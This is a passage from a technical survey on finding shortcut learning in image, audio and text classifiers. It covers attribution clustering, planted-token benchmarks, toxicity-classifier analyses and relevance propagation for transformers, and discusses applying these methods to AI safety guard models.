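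Someone who knows that the cue is background brightness can look through fifty such plots and pick the one that separates dark images from bright ones, but without that knowledge there is no reason to prefer any plot, since each shows different clusters. Delzer and Bender themselves question whether a person who did not know the shortcut, or even that there was one, could have reproduced their results. The five successes are therefore best read as an upper limit on what SpRAy would have found in these networks without prior knowledge of the shortcut.

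The researchers also measured how much SpRAy's errors matter for repairing a classifier. They tried four methods that need group labels, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups it gets wrong.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
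- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.

A fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If a bolder watermark changes the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the teacher judges that the correct answer is still "not smiling", and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

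| Average over the four groups (true labels / SpRAy labels) | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
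| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Averaged over these five settings, the four methods gained 10.6 percentage points with the true labels and 7.8 with SpRAy's. On the two medical datasets, they gained 5.8 points with the true labels and 1.5 with SpRAy's, so SpRAy's labels helped least on the data most like a real application. Individual results are noisy. For example, RR-ClArC did better on symmetric Squares with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones, although the two sets were nearly identical. The researchers chose among repaired networks by their validation scores, which depended heavily on two images from each rare group.

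CFKD had the best average in six of the nine settings when the other methods used true labels. It needs a teacher who can tell when a change to an image should not affect its label, though nobody has to name the cue beforehand. In the study, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, and a developer who does not know the shortcut would not have such data. A human expert could be the teacher for smiles. For Camelyon17, the researchers could not tell from the altered images why the method had failed.

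### Naming shortcuts in sound

After clustering, a person still has to work out what the members of each group have in common. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses language models for this step. Its method divides a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silences different combinations of pieces and records how the classifier's output changes. It uses these changes to estimate how important each piece is, then silences all but the most important 10%. Six audio captioning models each describe what is left. A language model reads the captions for 30 recordings of a class and lists five concepts that recur in that class and not in others. The method keeps a concept if it was found from the captions of at least three of the six models.

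The researchers paired each of five sounds with another that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. They trained one classifier on applause recordings that all contained laughter and another on applause recordings without any, and did the same for the other pairs. To check whether a classifier had learned the shortcut, they tested it on recordings with and without the accompanying sound. The recordings of the other classes were the same in both tests.

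| Sound and its companion | Recall with the companion | Recall without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

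Recall here is the average of the share of target sounds recognised and the share of other sounds correctly rejected. It fell significantly for every pair except dogs and clocks, so four of the five correlations had become shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of them. For birds and wind it produced only "continuous sound", which a developer could have followed up by listening to the recordings. There were no false alarms, as the method detected no clock for the dog classifier and none of the companion sounds for the five classifiers trained without them.

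That count covers only the planted sounds. The applause classifier trained without laughter also yielded "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues traced the beeps to music that the silencing had cut off abruptly, and the explosion to captioning models that labeled dense clapping as an explosion. A developer who did not know what had been planted would have had to investigate these leads along with the real ones. The results also come from one of the twelve combinations of settings the researchers tried.

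Still, the method has an advantage over clustering, which can miss a shortcut that a classifier uses on every example. Every applause recording in the training data contained laughter, and the caption "laughter" is suspicious even if it appears for the whole class. But the method depends on cutting out the important part of an input and describing it, which is easy enough with words but not with a set of activations, which has no obvious caption.

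### Planted words in text classifiers

The standard design for text is older. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, wanted to know which attribution methods a developer should trust, since different methods often disagree about the same prediction. In one film review, the word "eastwood" got the highest score from one method and the lowest from two others, so a developer who suspected that the classifier judged films by the names in them could not have used these scores to check.

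The usual way to test an attribution is to delete the highest-scoring tokens and measure how far the prediction falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey of attribution methods, lists this test among several measures of faithfulness, meaning how well an attribution reflects what the classifier does, and notes that the measures are not equivalent. Deletion also produces mangled sentences unlike those in the training data, so the prediction may fall for reasons unrelated to the deleted word. When a planted token determines the label, researchers can compare the scores with a known correct answer.

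Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of rule, using invented tokens that occurred nowhere else in the data:

- In the single-token rule, the token #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- In the token-in-context rule, #0 and #1 determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
- In the ordered-pair rule, both tokens are present and whichever comes first gives the label.

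The more complicated rules imitate real shortcuts. Film-review classifiers had learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. The "3" in such a rating means nothing without the words after it. To stop the classifier from relying on a special token alone, the researchers also scattered such tokens through ordinary examples without changing the labels.

The researchers planted each rule in three datasets: short film reviews (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They sampled existing texts from each, inserted the tokens, set the labels according to the rule and added the results to the original data, enlarging the dataset by 20%. They then trained BERT and LSTM classifiers. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers often adapt for classification. An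 LSTM is an older type of network that processes a text token by token.

The classifiers had learned the rules. On new texts in which the rule determined every label, they scored at least 99.7%. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so only the planted tokens could have revealed the labels. On the ordinary test sets, the classifiers with planted shortcuts scored on average no more than 0.6 points below those without, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to suspect a shortcut.

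### Very different answers about the same classifier

A text classifier first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The simplest method in the comparison calculates the gradient, which shows how much the output would change if each of these numbers changed slightly. This gives hundreds of values per token, which have to be combined into one score. The gradient's length as a vector (its norm) treats positive and negative values alike, while the average lets them cancel. If a token's gradient were (3, −3), its norm would be about 4.2 and its average 0.

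Integrated gradients is more elaborate. It starts from a baseline *b* that stands for an empty input, moves to the real input *x* in *m* small steps, and averages the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

The scores sum approximately to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. This property is attractive, like conservation in LRP, but it constrains only the total, so the method can still assign large scores to the wrong tokens.

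The fourth method, LIME, hides random sets of tokens, records the classifier's answers and fits a linear model to them. Each token's weight in that model is its score.

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the top-scoring tokens that were planted. They looked at the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others, so a method that always finds one token of a pair and never the other has a precision of 0.5. These are the results for BERT:

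| Method | Toxicity, single token | Toxicity, token in context | Toxicity, ordered pair | Average over all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 trials | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

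Every row concerns the same classifiers and the same planted tokens. The crudest method, taking the norm of the gradient, found the tokens almost every time, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline missed more than half of them. Averaging the gradient instead of taking its norm gave much worse results. On the toxicity data, a developer reading down a list of tokens ranked by the gradient norm would have covered the planted ones after one or two tokens. With the averaged gradient, the developer would have had to read 48 to 70 tokens on average for the first two rules and 72 for the ordered pair.

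No method was best in every test. On the LSTM, the gradient norm usually found only one token of a pair, and on the toxicity data it ranked the single planted token first only 37% of the time. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding worked perfectly for single tokens on the LSTM but badly on BERT. Even on the LSTM, its precision dropped to 0.35 for the token-in-context rule in long film reviews. A developer who chose this method because it passed the easiest test would have been badly misled on a slightly harder one.

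These results matter for clustering because a clustering algorithm can only group the attributions it receives. If the attributions miss the cue, even a good algorithm will probably group them by something else. Delzer and Bender's experience with heatmaps suggests that consistent attributions matter too. Attributions that are wrong in the same way for every example with the cue could still form a group, but they would direct the analyst to the wrong words.

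### Newer models and activation features

The ranking for BERT doesn't hold for larger language models either. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared methods on 60 failures by these models and found plain gradients less faithful than two forms of relevance propagation. In one example, where the model broke a rule about commas, the gradient scores were highest for words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while relevance propagation emphasised "not allowed" and "commas". *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to choose tokens for steering a model's behaviour, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried.

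The studies used different models and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict one another. But a developer can't assume that the best method in a 2021 paper will also be the best for a guard model built on a recent language model. It is safer to plant a shortcut in a copy of that guard and see which method finds it. This requires retraining the guard, which is affordable for a small model but less so for one with 9 billion parameters.

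For activation probes, attribution methods usually score SAE features instead of tokens. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether these scores predict the effect of changing the features directly. SHAP is a widely used method that divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging over their possible combinations. Across 116 features, the correlation between a feature's SHAP importance and the effect of changing it was statistically significant but weak, at 0.26 for linear classifiers and 0.28 for small neural networks. For linear classifiers, SHAP did not usefully predict the direction of the effect, with a correlation of −0.05, compared with 0.41 for the classifier's own weights.

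A feature at the top of a probe's attribution list is therefore only a candidate, and a low-ranked one may still matter. Researchers have also planted correlations for classifiers that use SAE features. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a benchmark task in which the classifier should predict a concept such as a person's profession, but the training data link profession with gender. The experimenters switch off the features identified as encoding gender and measure accuracy on balanced data. The task tests whether a known shortcut can be removed cleanly, so someone must already have thought of gender.

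### Tracing a verdict to an actor's name

The planted tokens in the 2021 tests were meaningless symbols that always gave the right label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more realistic shortcut. In a set of about 25,000 film reviews, they put one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to classify the reviews.

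The model relied on the names even when they appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews. Replacing the original actor's name with the one linked to the opposite sentiment lowered accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative reviews. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model's predictions followed them almost completely.

The researchers then ran the model on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a random name, and swapped the activity of individual components between the two runs to see which components affected the verdict. Most of the effect came from a few attention heads in the last layers. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to a later one. These heads copied information about the name to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its verdict, and shifted the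 verdict in one direction. Restoring only this route in reviews with a random name reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

Their attribution method, head-based token attribution (HTA), scores each token by its contribution through these heads:

$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot LD\!\left(x_i^{l-1}\,W^{l,h}_{VO}\right)$$

The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains the heads whose output shifts the verdict by more than a chosen amount. For head *h* in layer *l*, $A_{T,i}$ is the attention from the last token *T* to token *i*. The expression in brackets is what the head would copy from that token, and *LD* measures how far this favours one label over the other. If a head gives a name an attention of 0.6 and the information it would copy favours "negative" by 4 units, the name scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. A word with an attention of 0.05 and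 an effect of 2 units scores 0.1.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with integrated gradients and LIME by putting the planted name and then a random name into each of 1,000 positive reviews and measuring how well each method's scores separated the two. HTA and LIME both had a higher AUC than integrated gradients. HTA also left the widest gap between planted and random names relative to the spread of the scores, which helps a developer who has to choose a threshold without knowing the shortcut. HTA needs one run of the model per text, compared with a thousand or more for LIME.

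The misleading names did an average of 30 percentage points of damage. Switching off the heads that HTA selected reduced this to 6 points and changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than one point. HTA also found a shortcut that nobody had planted, the rating "4/10" at the end of a review, which LIME and integrated gradients barely detected.

The comparison left out the gradient norm, the best method on BERT. The researchers designed HTA after observing how GPT-2 handled actors' names and then tested it on actors' names, so the test favoured it. The test also measured only whether the method could tell a planted name from a random one in a known position, whereas a developer would have to find a suspicious word anywhere in the text. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that a language model may gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop. HTA would then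 give the full stop a high score, and a developer might mistake the model's legitimate use of the sentence's meaning for a shortcut.

### Weaker, overlapping and less obvious cues

Real shortcuts rarely predict the label every time. When Eshuijs and colleagues put each name in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and gave a fifth of those reviews the opposite label, misleading names still lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points. A drop of that size could matter a great deal to people whose messages contain the cue, but the shortcut behind it is harder to detect. As the planted names became rarer in training, the response of GPT-2's most important head to them became harder to distinguish from its response to random names. High scores on shortcuts that always work are therefore little evidence that a method will find weaker ones.

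Real shortcuts also occur together. A collection of jailbreaks may differ from ordinary messages in its role-play frames, vocabulary, length and layout. Delzer and Bender defined only one cue per dataset, and a black bar and some coloured backgrounds still interfered. Overlapping cues also make a shortcut harder to confirm. If any of three cues is enough to trigger the classifier, removing one changes nothing, and the developer may wrongly conclude that that cue was harmless.

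An invented token has no meaning apart from the rule, so any reliance on it is a mistake. But the word "bomb" is real evidence that a message may be dangerous, so a good classifier should give it some weight, and an attribution doesn't show how much is too much.

Some cues aren't tied to particular words. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted style shortcuts, such as putting some reviews in a Shakespearean style, and concept shortcuts, in which the opinion of one aspect of a beer was linked with the label for another. It also varied the strength of each shortcut on a scale from 0 to 1. Because style is spread over a whole text, highlighting the most important words may show ordinary words with nothing obvious in common. Bastings and colleagues limited their tests to words largely for this reason. But the gloomy tone that may explain part of the compliance probe's score is also a cue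 that isn't tied to particular words.

The hardest problem to remove is that, in all of these studies, the people who ran the search knew which shortcuts they had planted. A fairer test would use two teams. The first would plant several shortcuts of different strengths in one safety classifier, and perhaps none in another, then hand over both without saying which was which. The second would choose its own layers and thresholds, decide when to stop, and report its findings before seeing the answers. Its hits, misses and false alarms would show how much a developer could expect from the same search before a release.

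## Clustering attributions in toxicity and other text classifiers

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell. This makes sense for photographs, because the bottom right corner of one photograph corresponds to the bottom right corner of another. But the fifth word of one message doesn't correspond to the fifth word of the next, and messages vary in length. Clustering a text classifier's attributions therefore requires first turning each text's scores into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers in which each position means the same thing for every text.

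### From word scores to vectors

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, tried two ways of clustering attributions. Both start from the gradient norm, the method that had found planted tokens most reliably in BERT.

The simpler result is a vocabulary vector, with one position for every token in the classifier's vocabulary (about 30,000 for BERT). Each position holds the token's attribution score in the text, or zero if the token does not occur. If a token occurs several times, the vector keeps the score with the largest absolute value. The researchers usually set all but the five highest scores to zero. They then scaled each vector to length 1, because the raw scores of different texts are not comparable.

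In this invented example, a classifier has flagged three messages: "Imagine two thieves pick a lock" (A), "Imagine two chemists make a poison" (B) and "How do thieves pick a lock" (C). To keep the example small, the vectors include only the two highest scores.

| Message | Highest attributions | imagine | lock | pick | poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | imagine 2.4, lock 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
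| B | imagine 1.2, poison 0.5 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| C | lock 0.8, pick 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

Multiplying two vectors position by position and adding up the products gives their similarity. It is 0.85 for A and B, 0.31 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. A clustering algorithm would therefore group A with B, although A shares more words with C. The group reflects the role-play frame that the classifier relied on, not the subject of the messages.

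If message B began with "pretend" instead of "imagine", its similarity to A would drop to zero, because the two words have different positions in the vector. The second recipe avoids this by using the classifier's own embeddings. It multiplies the embedding $E_j$ of each token by the token's entry $r_j$ in the vocabulary vector and adds up the results:

$$e = \sum_j r_j E_j$$

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, "imagine" and "pretend" are both (1, 0), and "lock", "pick" and "poison" are all (0, 1). A and the altered B then both become (0.92, 0.38), so their similarity is 1. C becomes (0, 1) after scaling, and its similarity to A is 0.38. But the positions no longer stand for words, so the analyst has to reread the texts to find what a group has in common.

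Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, had already built vectors much like these for a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. They weighted the embeddings by LRP relevance. In one version, each number in an embedding had its own weight, which helps with words that have several meanings.

### A planted rule and film ratings

To check their method, Ebert and colleagues planted a token-in-context rule in short film reviews, and BERT learned it perfectly. They took the test reviews that BERT had given one of the two labels and sorted them into three groups with k-means. Of these reviews, 227 contained the planted pair of tokens. With vocabulary vectors, one group contained exactly those 227 reviews. The result also held with 20 groups, which is useful because a developer would not know the right number.

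However, the same check also worked without attributions. BERT places a marker token at the start of every text and bases its label on the final activations at that marker, which can serve as a summary of the text. When the researchers clustered these activations, they found the same 227 reviews.

In a harder test, the researchers sampled 2,500 ordinary IMDB film reviews that the classifier had labeled negative and sorted them into five groups. In four groups, the tokens with the highest attributions were words such as "awful" and "boring". In the fifth, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", and most reviews contained a rating such as "4/10".

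The researchers used search patterns to find 245 reviews in the sample with such ratings. They then calculated each group's precision (the share of its reviews that contained a rating) and recall (the share of all 245 that it included). The table shows the group with the highest precision for each kind of vector.

| What the vectors contain | Planted rule: precision, recall | Film ratings: precision, recall |
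|---|---|---|
| Word statistics only | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.12, 0.19 |
| Average of the embeddings | 0.35, 0.62 | 0.16, 0.13 |
| BERT's summary of the text | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.12, 0.58 |
| Vocabulary vector, gradient norm | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.50 |
| Embedding vector, gradient norm | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.53 |
| Vocabulary vector, integrated gradients | 1.00, 0.85 | 0.13, 0.16 |

About 10% of the sample contained a rating, so a precision of 0.12 is barely better than picking reviews at random. BERT's summary found the planted rule perfectly but was nearly useless for finding ratings. Integrated gradients also did well on the planted rule and failed on the ratings. A developer who checked either method only on the planted tokens would have trusted it too much.

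Even the best vectors missed about half of the ratings. Most of the missed reviews had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens, and they were scattered across the other groups. A cue can therefore be much more common in the data than the size of its cluster suggests. A developer who removed only the clustered reviews from the training set would leave many of the ratings in place.

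Other researchers had already found the ratings by reading reviews, so this result, like the horse tag, shows that clustering can recover a known shortcut.

### Redirect notices and insults

Ebert and colleagues studied a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Their classifier was right on 93% of the test comments, but only about 10% were toxic, so labelling every comment harmless would have been right on about 90%. When they plotted the vocabulary vectors of 10,000 test comments with t-SNE, they noticed a dense, separate cluster of harmless comments. Every comment they inspected in that cluster began with "redirect talk:" followed by a page title.

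Software wrote these notices, which made up almost 1% of the training data and slightly more than 1% of the test data. A classifier learns nothing from them about how abuse differs from ordinary conversation, and they make the test easier. Neither clustering by word statistics nor clustering by BERT's summary grouped them together.

This is the closest text counterpart to the aeroplane padding, but the evidence is weaker. Ebert and colleagues did not report adding "redirect talk:" to abusive comments, so it is unknown whether the phrase could cause the classifier to miss an insult.

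They did test other words this way. They averaged the vocabulary vectors of all the toxic training comments and took the ten tokens with the highest averages, leaving out rare ones. They then inserted each token at a random place in 10,000 harmless comments and measured how much the classifier's toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose. They also hid every occurrence of these tokens in toxic comments and measured how much the score fell. For comparison, they used the ten words most strongly linked with toxicity in word statistics, and 13 identity terms compiled by other researchers.

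| Source of the terms | Average rise when inserted | Average fall when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attributions | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Word statistics | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Prepared list of identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Averaged attributions were thus the best guide to the words that changed this classifier's output. But the ten words were insults and swear words, including "idiot" and "stupid". Adding an insult to a harmless comment can make it toxic, so a good classifier's output should often change too. The test also didn't use clustering.

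Any rise caused by an identity term would be much stronger evidence of a shortcut. The average of 0.06 across 13 terms and thousands of random comments is reassuring, but it can hide serious errors. The same classifier scored a comment objecting to disrespect towards gay people at 0.85. When the researchers clustered the 487 test comments containing the word "gay", they found groups of harmless comments in which words such as "LGBT" and "sexuality" also had high attributions. They concluded that developers adding harmless examples of the word should choose other contexts, because the classifier already handled these contexts.

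The vectors can also help explain individual mistakes. Among 200 misclassified comments, the researchers picked 28 whose classification made no sense to them. One, which the classifier had labeled toxic, said "fine with me" and ended with a stray "ck". The training comments with the most similar vectors contained swear words that people had broken up with spaces or punctuation, leaving "ck" as a separate token. The classifier had apparently learned to treat that fragment as a sign of abuse. A guard trained on deliberately misspelled requests could plausibly learn a similar shortcut.

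The researchers found a plausible explanation for 22 of the 28 errors with vocabulary vectors, 20 with word statistics and 6 with BERT's summary. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that the difference between 22 and 20 may mean nothing.

### Word order, length and sentence structure

Both recipes discard word order. "The guard attacked the prisoner" and "the prisoner attacked the guard" have the same vector if their words have the same scores. If a classifier has learned an ordered-pair rule like the one Bastings and colleagues planted, the texts with the two tokens might still form a group, but a matching group would appear under the other label, and the vectors would not show why the labels differ.

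Text length and word position are also missing. If a guard has learned that long messages are usually jailbreaks, the highest-scoring words may be ordinary ones that differ from message to message. The same problem arises if the guard uses only the opening sentence.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, searched for patterns that include structure. A grammar in their sense is a set of rules that build a sentence step by step, by replacing abstract symbols with further symbols or with words. Each rule has a probability. A program adjusts the probabilities to fit the sentences in a dataset, without using the labels, and then works out the likeliest way to build each sentence. The result is a tree whose branches correspond to phrases. The researchers look for branches that reveal a lot about the label, as measured by mutual information:

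$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z,y} p(z,y)\,\log\frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}$$

*Z* is 1 if the branch occurs in a text and 0 if it doesn't, and *Y* is the label. In a balanced set of 1,000 texts, a phrase that occurs in 100 texts, 90 of them harmful, has a mutual information of about 0.058 bits. A phrase that occurs in only 10 texts, all harmful, has about 0.010 bits. The measure therefore favours common cues, and a rare cue may rank low even if it is perfectly reliable.

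In the IMDB reviews, one symbol in the grammar produced ratings in many forms, including "3 out of 10", "my grade: d" and scores in stars. These share few tokens, so vocabulary vectors could easily separate them. The grammar also showed that negative reviews were almost three times as likely as positive ones to mention the film's length.

For tasks with two sentences, Friedman and colleagues used a grammar that builds both at once and matches their parts. In one task, the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the sentences had opposed verbs in matching positions, such as "standing" and "sitting", the label was "contradiction" 93% of the time. BERT was right on 99% of the test pairs that followed this pattern and on 56% of those that broke it.

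The researchers then wrote sentence pairs in which opposite words described different things. One pair had black dogs in the first sentence and a white ball in the second, which do not contradict each other. For 71% of the examples that BERT had originally got right, at least one such edit made it answer "contradiction". A list of important words could have included "black" and "white" but would not have shown that BERT ignored which nouns they described.

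A guard that judges a chatbot's answer also reads a pair of texts, the request and the response. But the computation needed to match two sentences grows with the cube of each one's length, and the researchers had to leave out pairs whose lengths in words had a product of 225 or more, such as two 15-word sentences. They did not test their method on toxicity data. The method also describes patterns in the dataset, so finding out whether a classifier uses them takes a separate experiment.

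*ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) captures some word order with less computation. Each of its patterns consists of one or two words or parts of speech, with a fixed number of words between them if there are two, such as "the" followed two words later by a verb. This tool, too, uses only the dataset.

### Patterns written as small programs

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose the patterns. The model reads training examples without their labels and writes each suspected cue as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The programs can count list items, measure length or check whether one word comes before another. The method runs them on the data and keeps those associated with a label in two separate samples.

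The method then tests whether the classifier uses the cue. One language model rewrites texts to remove the cue while preserving their meaning, and another checks the rewrites. If the classifier becomes significantly less confident in the associated label, the method counts the cue as one the classifier uses. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

This step changes the results. In the two-sentence task, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither BERT nor RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, relied on this cue. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that the method had selected and RoBERTa on six, so two classifiers trained on the same data can have different shortcuts.

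Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Six of the ten patterns it selected contained identity terms, and together they covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked. The ten words most strongly linked with toxicity by word statistics were all insults, so the method was much better than word statistics at finding words that should not count as evidence of abuse. Removing the patterns affected both classifiers, although one of the ten had too little effect on BERT when the rewrites removed only that pattern.

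These results seem to conflict with the small effect Ebert and colleagues measured for identity terms. But the studies used different comments, and inserting a term at random differs from rewriting a comment in which someone had used it. A developer should therefore be cautious about taking a low average from one dataset as evidence that a classifier treats identity terms fairly.

The method can express length and order, which vocabulary vectors cannot, but it misses tone and topic because they are hard to write as a simple true-or-false program. Its rewrites also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too high. Although the study is from 2026, its classifiers belong to the same generation as those of Ebert and colleagues. Their BERT had 109 million parameters, while current guards have billions.

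### Relevance propagation for transformers

Current guards, like BERT, are transformers, which are networks built around attention heads. The LRP rule for image networks covers only neurons that add up their inputs. An attention head also multiplies the information from each token by an attention weight, and both quantities depend on the text.

When attention is multiplied by the information from a token, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) splits the relevance of the product equally between the two factors. If a head gives a token an attention weight of 0.6 and the information from that token has the value 4, the product is 2.4. If the product's relevance is also 2.4, the attention and the information each receive 1.2. An earlier version of LRP treated the attention as fixed, so it ignored why the model attended to one token rather than another. Such a method could miss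 a cue that works by drawing attention to itself.

The attention values come from a function called softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. AttnLRP passes relevance back through it with this rule:

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a score and $s_i$ is the share it receives. The subtraction is there because one token can gain attention only if others lose it. A constant term absorbs some of the relevance, so the total is no longer exactly the same in every layer.

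Achtibat and colleagues tested several attribution methods on film reviews with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa 2. They replaced the tokens of each review one by one, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured how far apart the two sets of outputs were. A good attribution method produces a large gap. AttnLRP scored 2.50, the earlier version of LRP 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23 and random attributions about zero. They didn't test the gradient norm, so the comparison doesn't show whether AttnLRP would have improved on the vectors of Ebert and colleagues.

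AttnLRP is also efficient enough for large collections of text, because it needs only about one backward pass per text, whereas methods that hide tokens one at a time need a run for every token. AttnLRP also computes the relevance of neurons inside the model, so a developer could cluster those values for a guard, as Anders and colleagues did for image networks.

Later work has pointed out gaps in earlier versions of LRP for transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations skipped the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing methods also ignored the signals that encode each token's position, and so lost the relevance associated with it. A better vector can't restore positional information that the attributions leave out. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025)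 applies LRP's rules to the basic operations of a network, which avoids writing new code for every model design.

### Attributing a verdict written in words

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that clustered the attributions of a current guard model, though the search was too limited to rule one out. The methods above supply most of what such a study would need. Its designers would first have to choose which number to attribute, since a guard such as Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" instead of producing a single score.

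Before writing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Attribution can start from either the logit or the probability of "unsafe", but the probability hardly changes once the guard is confident. If only the two verdicts are possible, a cue that raises the logit lead of "unsafe" over "safe" from 6 to 8 raises the probability only from 0.9975 to 0.9997. Arras and colleagues and Achtibat and colleagues therefore start from scores before the final softmax.

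Using the logit for "unsafe" alone creates another problem, because some parts of the input raise both verdicts. The guard's instructions tell it to answer with one of the two words, so they make both more likely. Suppose the contributions are as follows:

| Part of the input | To "unsafe" | To "safe" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard's instructions | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The word "poison" | 4 | 1 | 3 |
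| The rest of the message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 3 |

Judged by the "unsafe" logit, the instructions matter most. The difference between the logits shows that "poison" decided the verdict:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{unsafe}} - \ell_{\text{safe}}$$

This is the most sensible score to attribute. A stricter or looser threshold changes only the value of Δ at which the system acts, and the attributions stay the same. Eshuijs and colleagues used such a difference for their GPT-2 classifier, which answered "A" for negative reviews and "B" for positive ones.

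*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* applies AttnLRP to the difference in logits between a wrong token and the right alternative in failures of general language models. The researchers found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. This step is easy for a guard, because its two possible verdicts are fixed. The researchers also excluded cases in which the logits differed by less than 1, since rounding error alone can shift the difference by about 0.5. A guard's attributions would therefore be less reliable for borderline messages.

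The study also found that special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, often receive a very large share of the relevance, so the researchers excluded them. Including them would make nearly all the vectors look alike. If two messages each had a score of 10 on the same marker and 1 on a word the other lacked, their similarity would be 0.99. Someone clustering a guard's attributions should probably also exclude its instructions and list of hazard categories, which appear in every input.

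Other problems are harder to solve. Among the failures that the researchers could explain, the most common pattern was too little relevance on words that should have mattered. A guard may miss a harmful request for the same reason, but a vector of the five highest scores cannot represent a word that the guard ignored. The researchers could not explain many of the failures in mathematics, even after tracing the relevance through the layers.

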